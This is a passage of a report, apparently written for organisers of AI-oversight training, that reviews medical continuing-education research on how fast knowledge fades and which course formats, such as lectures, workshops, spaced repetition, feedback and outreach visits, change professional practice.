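| 12 months | 58% | 55% | 50% |

After a year, the officials keep 8 of the 20 points if their scores follow the power curve, 5 if they follow the exponential curve and none if they follow the straight line. The three columns are almost the same after one month and identical after six, so an organiser who tests only at six months cannot tell which one the officials are following, and has to test after a year to estimate what is left by then.

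### Measured losses

The six-month half-life in this example is an assumption, but it is close to some measured values. The largest body of data is on physical skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on tasks that involve movement. People who did not use a skill lost half of their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months.

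A dissertation on the same subject, Tatel (2023), *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, found that accuracy fell in a straight line, by about 0.08 standard deviations per month. Tatel also tried curves, but they either fitted no better or implied that skills recover by themselves, which makes no sense. Each person may still follow a curve like the one Ebbinghaus described, because Tatel compared different people doing different tasks in different studies, and combining them can hide individual curves. Tatel also had little data on long gaps, since only 29 of the 493 intervals between training and testing were longer than six months.

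Tatel also applied the method of Winfred Arthur and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis of skill decay to studies of physical skills from that period. Between six months and a year, people lost about 1.1 standard deviations of accuracy. But that average came from six results and 79 people, and its confidence interval just includes no loss.

Resuscitation is the best-known case, because health workers rarely need it but must then do it correctly. In a study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they had qualified in it. Yang and colleagues reviewed research on advanced life support in 2012 and concluded that health workers lose both knowledge and skill within six months to a year, and skill faster than knowledge.

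Book knowledge lasts longer if people learned it thoroughly. In a 2010 review, the medical education researcher Eugène Custers concluded that students remember two thirds to three quarters of their basic science after one year and slightly less than half after two. He and Olle ten Cate later tested medical students and doctors, some of them decades after graduation. The students answered about 40% of the basic science questions correctly, and doctors with many years in practice answered 25 to 30%. But they had learned this material through months of teaching and examinations, and an official who hears about elicitation for an hour will probably forget it sooner.

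A few trials of short courses in Mansouri and Lockyer's synthesis tested doctors' knowledge twice. After a six-hour problem-based course on headaches, the effect fell from 0.73 on the day to 0.52 twelve weeks later, when the sample was also smaller. After a two-hour lecture on heart attacks, it fell from 0.96 to 0.70 in about six months. The fall is more believable than the numbers. Mansouri and Lockyer present them as correlations, and a correlation of 0.96 would mean that the trained and untrained doctors' scores hardly overlapped, which is implausible after a two-hour lecture.

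A third trial found no loss among general practitioners who took a 17-hour programme on adolescent health. The effect was 0.85 after 30 weeks and 0.86 after 55. The doctors presumably saw teenage patients throughout the year, so they had many chances to use what they had learned. Overseers differ a lot in how often they get such chances. A specialist at a regulator may read safety claims every week, whereas a legislative aide might see one a year, so the effects of the same course could last far longer for the specialist.

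The evidence on office work is less encouraging. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combines 111 results on training relevant to workplaces. The average loss was 0.38 standard deviations. It was close to zero within a day and between 0.24 and 0.84 over longer periods, with no simple relation to time. People lost most on tasks that demanded moderate thought and hardly any physical effort, which roughly describes reading a safety claim. Peer review is an even closer match, and in one trial reviewers had lost their small gains within six months.

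American medical boards have concluded that they can't rely on a doctor's memory for years at a time. Until recently, board-certified specialists took an exam every six to ten years. Rottman and colleagues report that all 24 boards are moving to frequent, short sets of questions with immediate feedback, partly because answering questions from memory slows forgetting.

### Facts, procedures and general rules

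Participants in a course on AI oversight learn facts, procedures and general rules of reasoning, and they forget these at different speeds. For example, they may learn the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, how to work out the highest failure rate still compatible with eight successes in eight attempts, and that a small sample can easily mislead.

Overseers easily forget isolated facts, but they can look them up if they remember that the facts exist. The resuscitation studies suggest that procedures with many steps are harder to relearn from a document, and people who have not practised them for months may skip a step without noticing. A written checklist helps people follow the steps, but not decide when to use it. General rules are the most valuable of the three because they apply to any filing.

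In 1986, Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett tested whether such rules can be taught in the abstract, which psychologists had doubted. They used the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample reflects the whole more reliably than a small one. In their first experiment, some adults and high-school students received brief training, while a control group received none. The training consisted of an explanation of the rule with a demonstration using coloured balls, worked examples, or both. Everyone then answered open-ended questions about everyday situations, such as how far to trust an impression from a short meeting. Both kinds of training led people to use the rule more often and more competently, and the combination worked best.

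In their second experiment, participants saw examples of only one type of problem, such as those about lotteries and other chance devices, and then answered questions of several types. They improved as much on the types they had not seen as on the one they had. Fong and colleagues concluded that people had learned the rule itself, not just how to handle one type of problem.

Both experiments took place in a laboratory immediately after the training, so participants could easily guess what the researchers wanted. Fong and colleagues avoided this in another experiment by telephoning students on an introductory statistics course, some at the start of the term and others at the end, and presenting the call as a survey of opinions about sport. One question asked why baseball's best newcomer usually does less well in his second season. The statistical answer is that an exceptional season is partly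 luck, which seldom repeats itself. About 16% of students gave this kind of answer at the start of the term and 37% at the end. This is a better test of transfer than nearly anything in the CME literature, because nobody had told the students to think about statistics. But the course lasted a whole term, and most students still didn't give a statistical answer at the end of it.

In a 1991 study, Fong and Nisbett taught students the law of large numbers with examples about either sport or ability tests, then tested them on both subjects, some immediately and some two weeks later. In the immediate test, students did equally well on both. After two weeks, they did worse on the subject that had not appeared in their training, although still better than students with no training. How well they remembered the examples made little difference to how well they used the rule, which Fong and Nisbett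 took as a sign that students had retained the rule separately from the examples.

The psychologists Reeves and Weisberg disagreed in 1993, arguing that the results also fit the view that people reason from remembered examples, since the training never completely separated the rule from concrete cases. On either view, the subject of the examples matters more as time passes. Performance on the unfamiliar subject had already begun to drop within two weeks, and an official may wait months for a relevant filing. Teachers of overseers would therefore do well to illustrate each rule with safety claims from several areas, such as biology, cyber security and automated research, because a course that uses only one may leave officials unprepared when the next filing concerns another.

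## Whether physicians change what they do

A doctor can do well on the Berlin questionnaire and still prescribe as before. To find out whether training changes practice, researchers have to compare the medical records, pharmacy claims or consultations of trained and untrained doctors some time after the course. They have now run more than 200 randomised trials of this kind.

Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of medical trials, published *Continuing education meetings and workshops* in 2021. The review covers 215 trials with more than 28,000 health professionals. Most were doctors, and most of the trials took place in North America or Europe, often in general practice. The reviewers searched for trials up to November 2016 and counted courses, seminars and workshops of every format as meetings. The previous version, published under the same title by Forsetlund, Bjørndal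 and colleagues (2009), covered 81 trials. They excluded trials that only tested knowledge, and accepted only objective measures of practice or patients' health, such as how often doctors prescribed antibiotics or ordered cholesterol tests.

### The average course

The groups in a trial rarely start out equal, so the reviewers used an adjusted risk difference, which is the gap between the groups after the course minus the gap before it. Suppose trained doctors follow a recommendation in 50% of cases before a course and 60% after it, while untrained doctors go from 48% to 53%. The gap grows from 2 to 7 percentage points, so the adjusted risk difference is 5 percentage points.

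Across 65 comparisons of trained and untrained groups, Cochrane reports a mean improvement of 6.79 percentage points. The median is only 4 because a minority of very successful courses raises the mean. The middle half of the results runs from 0.29 to 13 points, so training made little or no improvement in a quarter of the comparisons.

| Gain, in percentage points | Comparisons | Median | Middle half of results | Mean (95% confidence interval) |
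|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following recommended practice, 2009 | 36 | 6.0 | 1.8 to 15.9 | Not reported |
| Following recommended practice, 2021 | 65 | 4.0 | 0.29 to 13.0 | 6.79 (6.62 to 6.97) |
| Patients' health, 2009 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.1 to 4.0 | Not reported |
| Patients' health, 2021 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.0 to 4.0 | 3.30 (3.10 to 3.51) |

The 2009 rows include any programme that had a meeting, while the 2021 rows include only those consisting solely or mainly of meetings. This difference probably matters little, because the 2009 median for meetings alone was also 6 points.

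If untrained doctors would follow the recommendation in 50 of 100 decisions, they would follow it in 57 after a course with the mean effect and in 54 after a course with the median effect. The course therefore produces one more correct decision for every 15 to 25 that doctors make, and at least 43 of the 100 are still wrong.

Other trials measured counts, such as the number of prescriptions per patient. Across 28 comparisons, the mean improvement relative to the untrained group was 44% and the median was 20%. These percentages look more impressive mainly because they are relative. If untrained doctors order ten unnecessary tests a month, a 20% improvement means trained doctors order eight.

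### What a new course can expect

A reader could easily take the confidence interval, 6.62 to 6.97, for the range in which the next course will fall. But at least half of the 65 comparisons came out below its lower end. As Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, a confidence interval describes how precisely reviewers know the average effect. It does not describe how much the effect varies from one study to another. For that they recommend a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect in 95% of comparable studies:

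prediction interval = mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. Adding more studies shrinks SE but not τ, so the average becomes more certain while the next study's result stays as hard to predict as before. In an example from Siemens and colleagues, exercise programmes for people with heart failure improved quality of life by an average of 7.4 points on a 105-point scale. The confidence interval runs from an improvement of 4.5 points to an improvement of 10.3, while the prediction interval runs from an improvement of 20 points to a deterioration of 5.

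Cochrane's figures allow a rough calculation of the same kind for training. If the effects followed a bell curve, a middle half 12.7 points wide would correspond to a standard deviation of about 9.4, and the prediction interval would run from −12 to +26 points. The lower end is too pessimistic, because some of the spread is chance and the results bunch just above zero with a long tail of larger gains. In the 2009 review the worst result was −2 points and the best was 36. An organiser might therefore expect anything from 0 to 13 points, with 4 as the best single guess and a one-in-four chance of exceeding 13.

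The published interval also looks too narrow for the mean. Given how widely the 65 results are spread, a simple calculation gives a range of about 4.5 to 9.1 points for the mean. The published interval is only 0.35 points wide, so it can hardly come from a method that accounts for differences between trials.

Cochrane rates the evidence as of moderate certainty, but that rating does not reflect how much the results vary between trials. In 2009 the reviewers lowered their rating because the results were inconsistent and they could not fully explain why. In 2021 they lowered it instead because most trials gave too little information to rule out bias. Three of the reviewers, Reinar, Forsetlund and Rose (2021), explain in a Norwegian summary, *Etterutdanning kan bedre helsearbeidernes praksis og pasientenes helse*, that they had expected large differences between trials and did not mark the evidence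 down for them. "Moderate certainty" therefore means that meetings probably help a little on average.

### Smaller gains for patients

Patients gained less than might be expected from the changes in practice. Across 15 comparisons, the share who reached a treatment goal or had some other good outcome rose by a mean of 3.3 percentage points, but the median rise was 0.1 points, or one patient in a thousand. On continuous measures of health, the mean improvement was 8% and the median 2%.

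Some loss at this step is inevitable, because even a correct decision helps only some patients. The heart drug in the Berlin questionnaire example prevents one death for every 1,000 patients who take it. A course that raised its use by 7 percentage points would prevent one death among roughly 14,000 patients. No trial of ordinary size would detect that, even though the doctors had changed what they did.

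### Where the gains were larger

Doctors who started from a low level tended to improve more. Cochrane found this in 2021, although Forsetlund and colleagues had found no such relation in 2009. The clearest estimate comes from poorer countries, which supplied only a small part of the 2009 evidence. *The effectiveness of training strategies to improve healthcare provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2021) analysed 199 studies from 51 low- and middle-income countries. For every 10 percentage points lower a group started, it gained 1.1 to 1.5 points more from training, so a group that began at 30% would gain about 4 to 6 points more than one that began at 70%. People who already follow a recommendation most of the time have little room to improve.

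Attendance mattered too. If a course adds 10 points for those who attend and only 60% attend, the average gain across the whole group is 6. In the 2009 review, only 54% of the trials had attendance of 80% or more. Forsetlund and colleagues add that volunteers may already perform well in the subjects they choose, so those who stay away could have the most to gain.

Effects were also smaller in trials that followed doctors for longer. Rowe and colleagues compared trials with different follow-up times and estimated that the effect of training alone shrinks by 0.8 to 1.0 points a month and disappears after 20 to 22 months. *How does the effectiveness of strategies to improve healthcare provider practices* (Arsenault, Rowe and colleagues, 2021) used the same collection of studies but focused on 17 that had measured the effect of training more than once. Within those studies, the effect fell by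 only 0.19 points a month (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). At that rate, about half of a 7-point gain would remain after 18 months.

The slower estimate is more trustworthy, since it compares results from the same study over time, whereas trials with long and short follow-up may differ in many other ways. It is still uncertain, because when Arsenault and colleagues dropped the latest measurements, which came from very few studies, the confidence interval included zero decline. If the slower estimate is right, changes in practice last longer than much of the knowledge people gain from a course.

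The results for complex behaviour matter most for overseers, because assessing a safety claim takes far more judgement than ordering a test. For the 2009 review, two reviewers independently rated the complexity of the behaviour that each trial tried to change as low, moderate or high. They gave higher ratings when doctors had to do more things, when the task demanded complex judgements or skills, and when colleagues or the organisation also had to change. The adjusted risk difference was 4.7 points for simple behaviours, 10.5 for moderately complex ones and −0.3 for highly complex ones, so meetings had essentially no effect on highly complex behaviour.

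This result should be read with caution because the ratings were subjective, the three groups had only 36 comparisons between them, and moderately complex behaviours oddly improved more than simple ones. But the 2021 review, with many more trials, again pointed to larger effects for simple behaviours than for highly complex ones. This may be because a meeting can remind doctors to do something they already know how to do, but cannot give them years of practice or reorganise their clinic. Rowe and colleagues' finding that "topic complexity" made little difference does not contradict this, because they used the term for whether a course covered one topic or several.

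Meetings also had larger effects on outcomes with serious or moderately serious consequences for patients. In 2009 the gains for these were 7.1 and 9.8 points respectively, compared with 2.9 for matters such as the total number of tests ordered.

### Why these patterns are only clues

Randomisation makes the comparison within each trial fair, but nobody randomly assigned the trials to short or long follow-up, or to simple or complex behaviours. A trial of a complex behaviour may also have had poor attendance, a different kind of doctor or a weaker course, and a comparison between trials cannot separate the effect of complexity from the effects of these other differences.

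In the 2021 review, shorter meetings were associated with larger effects, as were meetings without skills training or follow-up prompts. This is probably because organisers hold short meetings when the message is simple and add skills training and reminders when they expect the change to be difficult, rather than because teaching skills makes doctors worse.

Some of these results may also be due to chance. The 2021 reviewers examined 22 possible explanations one at a time, and even if none mattered, about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% significance test. In 2009, Forsetlund and colleagues abandoned a plan to analyse several factors together because 36 comparisons were too few. The results for complexity, attendance and starting level are more credible than the rest because each has a plausible mechanism, but they remain hypotheses until somebody tests them within a single trial.

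Cochrane also found larger effects in trials at high risk of bias, and in trials that randomised doctors or clinics but then analysed patients as if each had been assigned separately. The mean of 6.79 points already excludes the trials at high risk of bias. Rowe and colleagues included such trials and report a median gain of 7.3 points from group training, with 5.1 in the better studies and 9.7 in the weaker ones. Forsetlund and colleagues suspected that trials with fewer than 100 professionals sometimes overestimate the effect, because the small trials in their review included many large gains and few losses to balance them.

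### Whether more trials would help

Cochrane's *Educational meetings and workshops for healthcare professionals* (2021) concluded that more trials comparing meetings with no meetings were unlikely to change its findings, and the reviewers said they would not update that comparison again. For the same reason, they did not search for trials published after November 2016, although the review came out almost five years later. They asked for randomised trials that compare one type of education with another. Others may have to take that up, because the group responsible for such reviews has closed after changes in its funding, according to a notice on the review.

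Their conclusion is reasonable for the average effect, which stayed small as the number of comparisons nearly doubled between the two versions. It is less convincing for complex behaviours, where there is little evidence and a few good trials could change the result.

Later reviews support the general result. *'It depends'* (Boaz, Baeza and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 systematic reviews, published between 2010 and 2022, of ways to get research findings into medical practice, including education, reminders and feedback. Most reported small effects, usually on what professionals did, and far fewer showed any benefit to patients. After three such overviews covering 86 reviews in all, Boaz and colleagues doubt that testing one technique after another will yield clear lessons, and want researchers to study how organisations support the use of evidence.

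Main and Anderson (2023), in *Evidence for continuing professional development standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, looked for an optimal amount of training on behalf of the Australian agency that registers health professionals, and found no direct evidence for one. The closest evidence was a study of American physicians whose training requirements had become stricter. Their average result in a national exam rose from the 50th to the 54th percentile, but the researchers could not link this to better care.

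### What it costs

Few researchers report what a course cost, and those who do count different things. Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness and Economic Benefit of Continuous Professional Development for Drug Prescribing*, reviewed 38 studies, 12 of which gave the cost of the training. They estimated that changing prescribing rates by 10% would cost between $152 and $3,441 per physician, in 2021 dollars. They warn against reading these figures literally, because the calculation assumes that doubling the spending would double the change.

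Much of the gap between the cheapest and most expensive programmes comes from which costs were counted. The cheapest, a workshop for 101 people, cost $18 per person and cut prescriptions by 1.2%, but its organisers counted only the catering. The most expensive, with 127 physicians, cost about $1,445 per person and cut prescriptions by 4.2%. Almost three quarters of that cost was the value of the physicians' own time. The $1,445 figure is the better guide for an employer, who has to do without staff during a course. In poorer countries, Rowe and colleagues put the median cost at $26 per health worker per day of training, based on only 11 studies.

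Training can pay for itself through cheaper prescribing. In a review of 38 studies, 33 compared drug costs with and without training, and 31 of those reported savings. The median saving was $79,373 among those that gave enough detail. But only 12 of the 38 studies were randomised, and few checked whether the cheaper prescriptions were appropriate. One expensive programme lost $879 per physician in its first year and would have needed about three and a half years to break even. In another study, doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics, as intended, but total drug costs rose because they prescribed more remedies for symptoms.

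The value of a course also depends on how often people make the decision it teaches. If a course costs $1,400 per person and has the median effect of 4 points for one year, a doctor who faces the decision 200 times that year will get eight more right, at $175 each. If the decision comes up only twice a year, as a major filing might for a small regulator, each additional correct decision costs $17,500.

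## Which formats work better

The median gain of 4 percentage points covers courses of every kind, from an hour's lecture to a week of workshops. If some formats work much better than others, an organiser who chooses well can expect more than the median. In head-to-head trials, researchers randomly assign people to one format or another. More often, they can only compare the gains from separate trials, each of which tested one format against no training. These comparisons give only clues, because the trials also differ in other ways.

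### Lecture or workshop

In a workshop, participants discuss cases, act out conversations or practise a skill, whereas in a lecture they mostly listen. Workshops ought to work better, because people who have to apply an idea find out what they have misunderstood, and a teacher can correct them on the spot.

Early reviews favoured interactive sessions over lectures. *Impact of formal continuing medical education* (1999) covers 14 randomised trials, seven of which gave enough data to calculate an effect on practice. Interactive and mixed sessions had an effect of 0.67 standard deviations, while lectures alone appeared to have none. But the confidence interval for that effect ran from 0.01 to 1.45, so the true effect could have been almost nothing or very large. The first version of Cochrane's review of meetings, from 2001, had more trials and also favoured interactive sessions. Six of ten comparisons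 of interactive workshops showed at least a moderate gain, which usually meant more than 10 percentage points. Only one of seven comparisons of lectures showed a significant gain, and only on one of its four measures.

Much of the later advice still rests on research from that period. Main and Anderson reproduce a count, based on a 2005 article, of how earlier reviews had rated each format's effect on clinicians' performance. Ten of the 20 reviews of lectures found no effect, and none found a high one. Eleven of the 13 reviews of interactive programmes found a moderate or high effect.

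Newer evidence favours lectures over purely interactive teaching or shows no clear difference. In 2009 Cochrane reported median gains of 13.6 points for meetings that mixed lectures with interaction, 6.9 for lectures and 3.0 for purely interactive meetings. In the 2021 version, lectures were associated with larger gains than interactive teaching. Only three trials in that version, with 370 participants in total, directly compared formats on whether professionals followed recommendations, and Cochrane rated their evidence as very uncertain. In poorer countries, Rowe and colleagues found that lectures outperformed interactive sessions by a median of 5 points in head-to-head studies, but they found no significant difference when they compared results across separate trials.

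Part of the explanation is that the early reviewers had few lecture trials, many of them small, and a small trial can easily miss a modest effect. In the earlier example of a trial with 200 officials, even a 12-point gain was compatible with no effect. The lecture trials could therefore have missed a true gain of 6 or 7 points, and the reviewers took the lack of significant results as a sign that lectures do not work.

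Differences in the tasks could explain why lectures later came out ahead, if organisers choose lectures for simple messages, as they probably do with short meetings. Suppose that workshops really are better, by 2 points on any task, but that most lecture trials concern simple tasks and most workshop trials complex ones:

| | Gain on simple tasks | Gain on complex tasks | Share of trials on simple tasks | Average gain across trials |
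|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 points | 0 points | 80% | 6.4 points |
| Workshop | 10 points | 2 points | 20% | 3.6 points |

A reviewer who saw only the last column would conclude that lectures work better. Rowe and colleagues found a similar contradiction for group size. Groups of up to 14 did 5.3 points better than larger ones in head-to-head studies, but about 6 points worse in comparisons across trials. This kind of selection cannot explain the lecture's 5-point lead in head-to-head studies, so lectures may still be as good as workshops for many purposes.

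The word "interactive" also covers very different formats. The 2001 review used it for both discussions among more than 19 people and supervised practice of a skill. What people practise may matter more than whether they take part in a discussion. Rowe and colleagues found that courses gained about 7 points more if participants practised on patients, and 6 to 10 points more if at least some of the training took place at their usual workplace. In one study, health workers taught to follow a fixed procedure after a screening test did 8.4 points better than those taught to use their own judgement. All of this evidence is low quality, and the results for practice and location come only from comparisons across trials. For overseers, the nearest equivalent would be a session at their agency in which they work through a real filing with a list of questions.

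Participants' preferences are not a reliable guide to which format works better. Bluestone and colleagues describe two small trials that compared lectures with problem-based learning, in which a group works through a case. Among 52 Canadian physicians studying asthma, the two groups learned equally well, but the problem-based group rated its course higher for educational value. Among 118 Dutch trainees studying mental health problems at work, knowledge gains were also similar, but the problem-based group seemed to improve its performance more and liked its course less.

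### Questions that come back

Spaced practice means returning to the same material at intervals, and retrieval practice means answering questions from memory instead of rereading. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again. Each new session probably also reminds learners of earlier ones and so strengthens those memories, as Fraundorf and colleagues (2023) explain in *Best practices and open questions in using testing to enhance learning and retention*. Spreading study out helps even when the total study time stays the same. People tend to avoid testing themselves because the effort makes them feel that they are learning badly.

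The best test of any format in this section comes from the American Board of Family Medicine, which certifies family doctors in the United States and sets them questions every quarter. Price, Wang and colleagues described the plan in *Spaced Repetition in a Cohort of Practicing Physicians* (2022), and *The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2025) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 26,258 family physicians and trainees to a control group or one of five repetition schedules. Between January 2021 and March 2022, doctors on these schedules saw six of their earlier questions again, either once or twice. Questions they had answered wrongly but confidently came first. In the second quarter of 2023, at least a year after the repetitions ended, everyone answered six rewritten questions on the same points.

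| Group | Correct answers to the original questions, sixth quarter | Correct answers to the rewritten questions, tenth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 43.2% | 52.4% |
| One repetition | 51.8% | 55.7% |
| Two repetitions | 62.2% | 60.1% |

The middle column partly reflects doctors' memory of the questions themselves. The last column is more relevant to real work, because doctors had to recognise the same point in a new form. In that column, one repetition added 3.3 percentage points and two added 7.7. These gains are modest, but they lasted at least a year and required only 6 to 12 extra questions per doctor. The five schedules gave similar results when the number of repetitions was the same, so organisers need not worry much about the exact interval.

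The trial measured the doctors' knowledge but not whether they treated patients differently. All the participants were also used to answering the board's questions, so officials without similar experience may drop out more often.

Repetition may also make people's confidence more accurate. Almanac's *Spaced Repetition Enhances Self-Rated Learning Confidence* (2025) summarises a study of 16,751 physicians from the same programme, in which confidence rose moderately after one repetition and strongly after two. But the researchers looked mainly at questions that doctors first got wrong and later got right, where greater confidence is justified. The result does not show whether doctors who were still wrong had become less confident, which an agency would most want to know.

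Sending material again may not be enough. In *Spaced education in medical residents*, researchers repeatedly emailed short notes on key points to hospital trainees, then tested them on points that had and had not appeared in the emails. Trainees after their first year made as many mistakes on the emailed points as on the others. First-year trainees made 17% fewer mistakes on the emailed points, a result that was only just significant. The effect may have been weak because people can skim a note, whereas they have to try to answer a question, but the trial did not compare notes with questions.

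Rowe and colleagues found that splitting a course into several sessions made little difference, which seems to contradict the family medicine trial. But their example of a split course is a four-day curriculum taught on four Mondays. Unless later sessions return to earlier material, participants cover each idea only once, as they would over four consecutive days.

For AI oversight, an organiser could send former participants six questions a quarter, along with the dated sheet of current facts, and change the setting of the questions each time. A question about eight failed attempts at a biology task could reappear three months later as one about eight failed attempts to break a safeguard.

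### Feedback on people's own work

Audit and feedback means measuring what professionals did and showing them the result, usually next to a standard or their colleagues' results. Professionals often don't get this information in their ordinary work. Rottman and colleagues point out that a doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis may never hear about it, or may learn of it by chance from a colleague or through a lawsuit.

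Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, which Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues updated in 2025, covers 292 randomised trials. The median gain in recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0 to 8.6. The mean gain was 6.2 points, with a confidence interval from 4.1 to 8.2. That interval is probably more realistic than the very narrow one for meetings, because the reviewers allowed for studies reporting several outcomes and for doctors in the same clinic behaving alike.

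Gains were larger when professionals saw their own results rather than their team's, when they were compared with the best performers, and when a respected colleague they already knew delivered the feedback. Discussion and a specific plan for improvement were also associated with larger gains. Most of these findings come from comparisons across trials. Head-to-head trials confirm that comparison with colleagues works better than no comparison, and that feedback works better when it directs people to the most important problems.

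The finding on repeated feedback has reversed. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* summarises the previous version of the review, which covered 140 trials, found a median gain of 4.3 points and associated repeated feedback with larger effects. The current version associates it with smaller effects. This is weak evidence that repetition does harm, because organisers may repeat feedback mostly when a habit is hard to change.

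Feedback can also be given after a course. Bluestone and colleagues describe a trial in which 122 general practitioners attended a two-hour workshop. Half then received six monthly visits from a nurse, who checked patients' records, gave feedback and left reminders. These doctors followed the guidelines significantly better than those who had only the workshop, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the reminders.

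Feedback is difficult to give overseers because it requires a known right answer. An auditor can check whether a doctor prescribed the recommended drug, because a guideline names it and the records show the prescription. But if a regulator accepts a developer's claim that a model is below the threshold for biological weapons, and no attack follows, the claim may have been right, or it may have been wrong and nobody with the necessary resources tried an attack. If the regulator wrongly rejects the claim and the developer withholds the model, nobody may ever find out that it was safe. Some claims do get a clear answer, for example when an outside tester breaks a safeguard that a developer had described as robust. But such answers mostly expose overly optimistic claims, so officials who learned only from them would become more suspicious and might start rejecting sound claims.

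An agency can partly address this problem by auditing how officials work, such as whether they asked about elicitation and recorded what the tests left out. However, this feedback rewards officials for asking the question even if they then accept a poor answer. The agency can also give the same filing to two officials separately and have them discuss their differences, although they may agree and both be wrong. Only documents with deliberately planted errors provide a reliable answer key. Feedback is also limited by how few comparable decisions some officials make. A legislative aide may make one a year, while a doctor's records hold hundreds.

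### Visits from a specialist

Pharmaceutical companies have long sent representatives to talk to doctors one at a time. Since the 1980s, universities and non-profit groups have used the same method to spread independent evidence about drugs, under the name academic detailing. The visitor goes to the doctor's workplace, asks what the doctor already knows and does, and adapts the message to the answers.

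Cochrane's 2007 review, *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients*, reports a median gain of 5.6 percentage points across 34 comparisons, with the middle half of the results between 3.0 and 9.0. Even visit programmes at the bottom of that range achieved something, whereas a quarter of courses achieved almost nothing. In eight trials that compared visits with another method, usually audit and feedback, visits did slightly better.

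*Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed later studies and found a median gain of 4.0 points in the 36 most reliable ones. Programmes that visited doctors individually produced a significant change in 20 of 29 outcomes, compared with 16 of 38 for programmes that used group meetings, mixed the two or did not specify the format. The median gains were 6.8 and 3.0 points respectively, but this difference could be due to chance. The earlier review had only three trials that directly compared individual and group visits, and their results were mixed.

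The effects of individual programmes varied widely. In Nepal, four monthly sessions of less than half an hour raised the share of health workers who followed guidelines on childhood diarrhoea by 48.5 points. In two Irish trials, clinics received a report on their own prescribing by post, and half of them also received a visit of 15 to 30 minutes to discuss it. The visits made no significant difference. Rowe and colleagues report a larger median gain for visits (9.9 points) than for group courses (7.3), but the figure for visits comes from only eight comparisons. Three studies compared visits with courses directly. Visits did better by 6 to 7 points in two of them, and there was practically no difference in the third.

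Visits suit overseers because few people at an agency read AI safety claims. A specialist could sit down with each of them, ideally while they are reviewing a real filing. The POPVOX Foundation already runs similar sessions for single congressional offices, although these teach staff to use AI tools. The specialist should not work for a developer whose claims the agency has to judge. Rome and colleagues describe academic detailing as a counterweight to drug companies, which have a financial interest in promoting newer and more expensive drugs. AI developers have a comparable interest in how officials read their evidence.

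### Printed material

Leaflets and written briefings are the cheapest format, and they work surprisingly well. *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health*, a 2020 Cochrane review, found that printed material alone improved practice by a median of 4 percentage points, the same as for meetings. The middle half of the results ran from 1 to 9 points. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate, although half of the randomised trials were at risk of bias in how they assigned participants. They could not tell which features made a leaflet effective.

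The two medians come from different trials, so they don't show that a leaflet can replace a course. Leaflet writers probably choose messages that fit on a page, such as a change in the recommended drug. In four small studies from poorer countries, group training usually did better than self-study, by a median of 2 to 9 points. Still, an agency has little reason to hold a meeting to tell its staff one new fact, such as the AI Act's new deadlines.

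### Online or face to face

The medium seems to matter less than what people do with it. Rowe and colleagues found that neither computers nor live video sessions made much difference to the effect of training on practice, though few of their studies involved computers. Bluestone and colleagues concluded that computer-based courses can equal or outperform live teaching, at lower cost, provided they use effective techniques such as cases, practice and feedback. The review of printed material includes one randomised trial, which compared the same text on paper and on a computer among 139 professionals. The computer version did 2 points worse, which the reviewers considered little or no difference.

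*Designing Tailored Web-Based Instruction to Improve Practicing Physicians' Preventive Practices* (Casebeer, Strasser and colleagues, 2003) describes another comparison, in which trainee doctors studied the care of heart attack patients on a website or on paper. Both groups scored about the same immediately afterwards and had forgotten equal amounts four to six months later, but the web group spent less time studying.

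Many online courses make poor use of the medium. Casebeer and colleagues cite a survey of medical education websites from 2000, in which 28% offered only text and 17% were interactive. They built a course to persuade doctors to test more young women for chlamydia, with three one-hour modules spread over 11 months. Doctors decided what to do in short cases and then saw their colleagues' answers. In early results from a randomised trial, doctors who took the course improved their knowledge, attitudes and skills more than a control group did.

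The 20-point advantage of internet courses on immediate tests came from comparing them with no course, so it does not show that they are better than classroom courses.

### How long a course should be

Almost no studies have tested training length directly. The 2021 Cochrane review has a catch-all group for other formats and durations, but only two trials in it measured professional practice, and they had 19 and 20 participants. Rowe and colleagues found little or no relation between duration and effect among courses shorter than 20 days, but they point out that organisers may have chosen a length that suited the content.

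The more detailed results on course length conflict. In head-to-head studies, longer courses may have worked better when they covered a single topic, but length made no difference when they covered several. In comparisons across trials, longer courses worked better only when they covered several topics.

Some very short formats can change a specific habit. Most of the visits Rome and colleagues studied lasted between 15 minutes and an hour. Nobody knows whether a third day adds anything to a two-day course on a task as complex as reading a safety case. Given the results for repeated questions, an organiser with three days could reasonably teach for two and divide the third into short sessions over the following year.

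### Combining formats

Adding a second format usually helps, but by less than the sum of the two effects. Rowe and colleagues found that group training improved health workers' practice by a median of 7.3 points on its own and 3.7 points when added to other measures. Rome and colleagues report a median gain of 5.4 points when programmes combined visits with feedback, reminders or similar support, and 1.6 points for visits alone, although that difference could be due to chance. Trials of audit and feedback also showed larger effects when they included more additional measures. In the 2009 Cochrane review, however, meetings improved practice no more when combined with other measures than when used alone.

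The effects in the table below are gains in recommended practice unless stated otherwise. The figures for practice come from trials with different tasks, so the gaps between 2.7, 4 and 5.6 points are too small to rank the formats.

| Format | Effect | Certainty | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop instead of lecture | Conflicting results, no reliable difference | Very low | Practice on the task itself |
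| Repeated questions | 3.3 points on a knowledge test after one repetition, 7.7 after two, at least a year later | Good for knowledge, unknown for practice | Questions with agreed answers, and at least two repetitions |
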